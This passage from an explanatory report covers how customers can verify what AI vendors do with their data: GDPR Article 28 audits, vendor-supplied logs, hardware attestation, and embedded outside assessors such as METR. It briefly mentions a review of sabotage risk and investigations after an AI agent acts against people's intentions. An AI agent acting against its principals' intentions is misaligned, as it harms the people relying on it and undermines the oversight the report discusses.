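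This is the strongest legal right a customer has to check what happens beyond its own log. In practice, a small shop can't afford to inspect a data centre, and a vendor with thousands of customers can't easily host an inspection for each of them. Article 28 also lets a vendor use approved codes of conduct and certifications as part of its proof. But a certificate showing that the vendor had a working deletion procedure last year wouldn't reveal that a court had suspended it last week.

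A written question would often be more useful than a visit. In June 2025, the shop could have asked OpenAI whether any legal duty currently required it to keep the shop's data beyond 30 days. The answer was yes, and getting it would not have required a server inspection.

The order also raised a legal problem that a log could not resolve. Article 28 allows a processor to depart from its instructions, or to keep data after the service ends, when EU or member-state law requires it, but a US court order is neither. In its post, OpenAI asks whether the order violates the GDPR, but answers only that it must follow the law and that the publishers' demand doesn't match its privacy standards.

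Article 28 is much less useful to the other people in this section. A researcher with a private Claude account probably has no processor contract and therefore no right to audit Anthropic. Someone who asks a GPT for a recipe has no contract with the advertiser that receives the message, and may not know the advertiser exists.

### Logs supplied by the vendor

A vendor could close much of the gap by giving each customer a log of what happened to that customer's data. For the support assistant, a useful log would need these fields:

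- the request number, which the shop's own log also contains
- the time the vendor stored each copy, and where
- every later access, with the person or program responsible and the stated purpose
- every transfer to another company
- the time the vendor deleted each copy

An analyst could use the shared request number to add the vendor's events to the shop's traces and run one conformance check on both. In May 2025, this check would have shown the first missing deletions within a day or so of the order, about three weeks before OpenAI's post, because API text from 13 April was due for deletion on 13 May.

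The vendor would have to keep these records longer than the data they describe. By default, OpenAI deletes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. This protects privacy, but an auditor who arrives in month three can't see the text and, unless OpenAI keeps a separate record, can't confirm when it was deleted. The vendor could keep just a request number and a few timestamps for years without storing what the customer wrote.

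Zero Data Retention shows the trade-off most clearly. The court order didn't affect customers with this agreement because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve, which protected them better than any audit could have. But the agreement also leaves no vendor log of inputs and outputs to inspect. If the shop chose it and then received a complaint about a reply, the only copy would be the shop's own. The shop should therefore decide what to log before it switches to such a service.

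The vendor would also control what goes into its log. The shop could check the number of requests against its own count, but it has no count of its own for accesses inside the vendor's company. If an employee read a conversation or a training job copied it, the log would show this only if the vendor's software recorded it. As with training records, a hash would protect old entries but not reveal missing ones.

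### Attestation of the vendor's software

Hardware attestation can give a customer evidence about the program that receives its data, so the customer doesn't have to rely on the vendor's word. The processor runs the program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. When the program starts, the processor hashes the code and signs the hash with a secret key built into the chip. The customer's software checks the signature with the chip maker, compares the hash with that of a version somebody has reviewed, and sends the data only if the hashes match. Apple uses this kind of check in Private Cloud Compute, its system for running AI requests from iPhones on its servers.

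For the shop, the reviewed program might receive a customer's message, run the language model, return the reply and store nothing. If the vendor added a line that copied messages to a training database, the hash would change and the shop's software would stop sending data. The shop could log each successful check as an event, so a trace would contain "verify model server" before "call model".

This event is better evidence than a contract, but a matching hash only identifies the code, and somebody still has to read the code to find out what it does. The check also covers only the protected program. If that program passes conversations to ordinary storage and another program deletes them after 30 days, the vendor could stop the deletions without changing the hash. Attestation would therefore have revealed the halt in deletions under the 2025 court order only if the deletion rule had been part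 of the attested code.

Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected memory. Finally, attestation covers only how data are handled from now on, so Mestre could not use it to learn what happened to chats from 2025.

### Assessors inside the company

Answering some questions requires someone who can look at the vendor's internal records and report to the public. Outside reviewers have had limited access of this kind. When METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. These sources are useful but depend on what the company has written down or what its staff choose to say. To find out whether a training job read customers' chats, a reviewer would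 do better to search the job's records.

Independent evaluators have since gained much closer access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

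These arrangements may not cover the use of customers' data. The assessors specialise in what models can do, how they behave and how they work internally. METR's July 2026 proposal for outside investigations after an AI agent has acted against people's intentions also concerns the behaviour of models. An assessor could find that an agent is safe without asking where the company got its training conversations.

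The access would suit a data audit well. An investigator who reconstructs why an agent misbehaved needs its instructions, tool calls and session records, and much the same records could show how Claude found the enzyme system. To extend the work to data use, the company would have to expand the agreed scope to include the lists of training data, the access logs for stored conversations and the deletion records.

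Even then, an assessor would examine the company's practices as a whole and would rarely follow one customer's request. That would be enough to answer some questions. For example, an assessor with the deletion records could have told every API customer in May 2025 that deletions had stopped, unless OpenAI treated the court order's effects as confidential.
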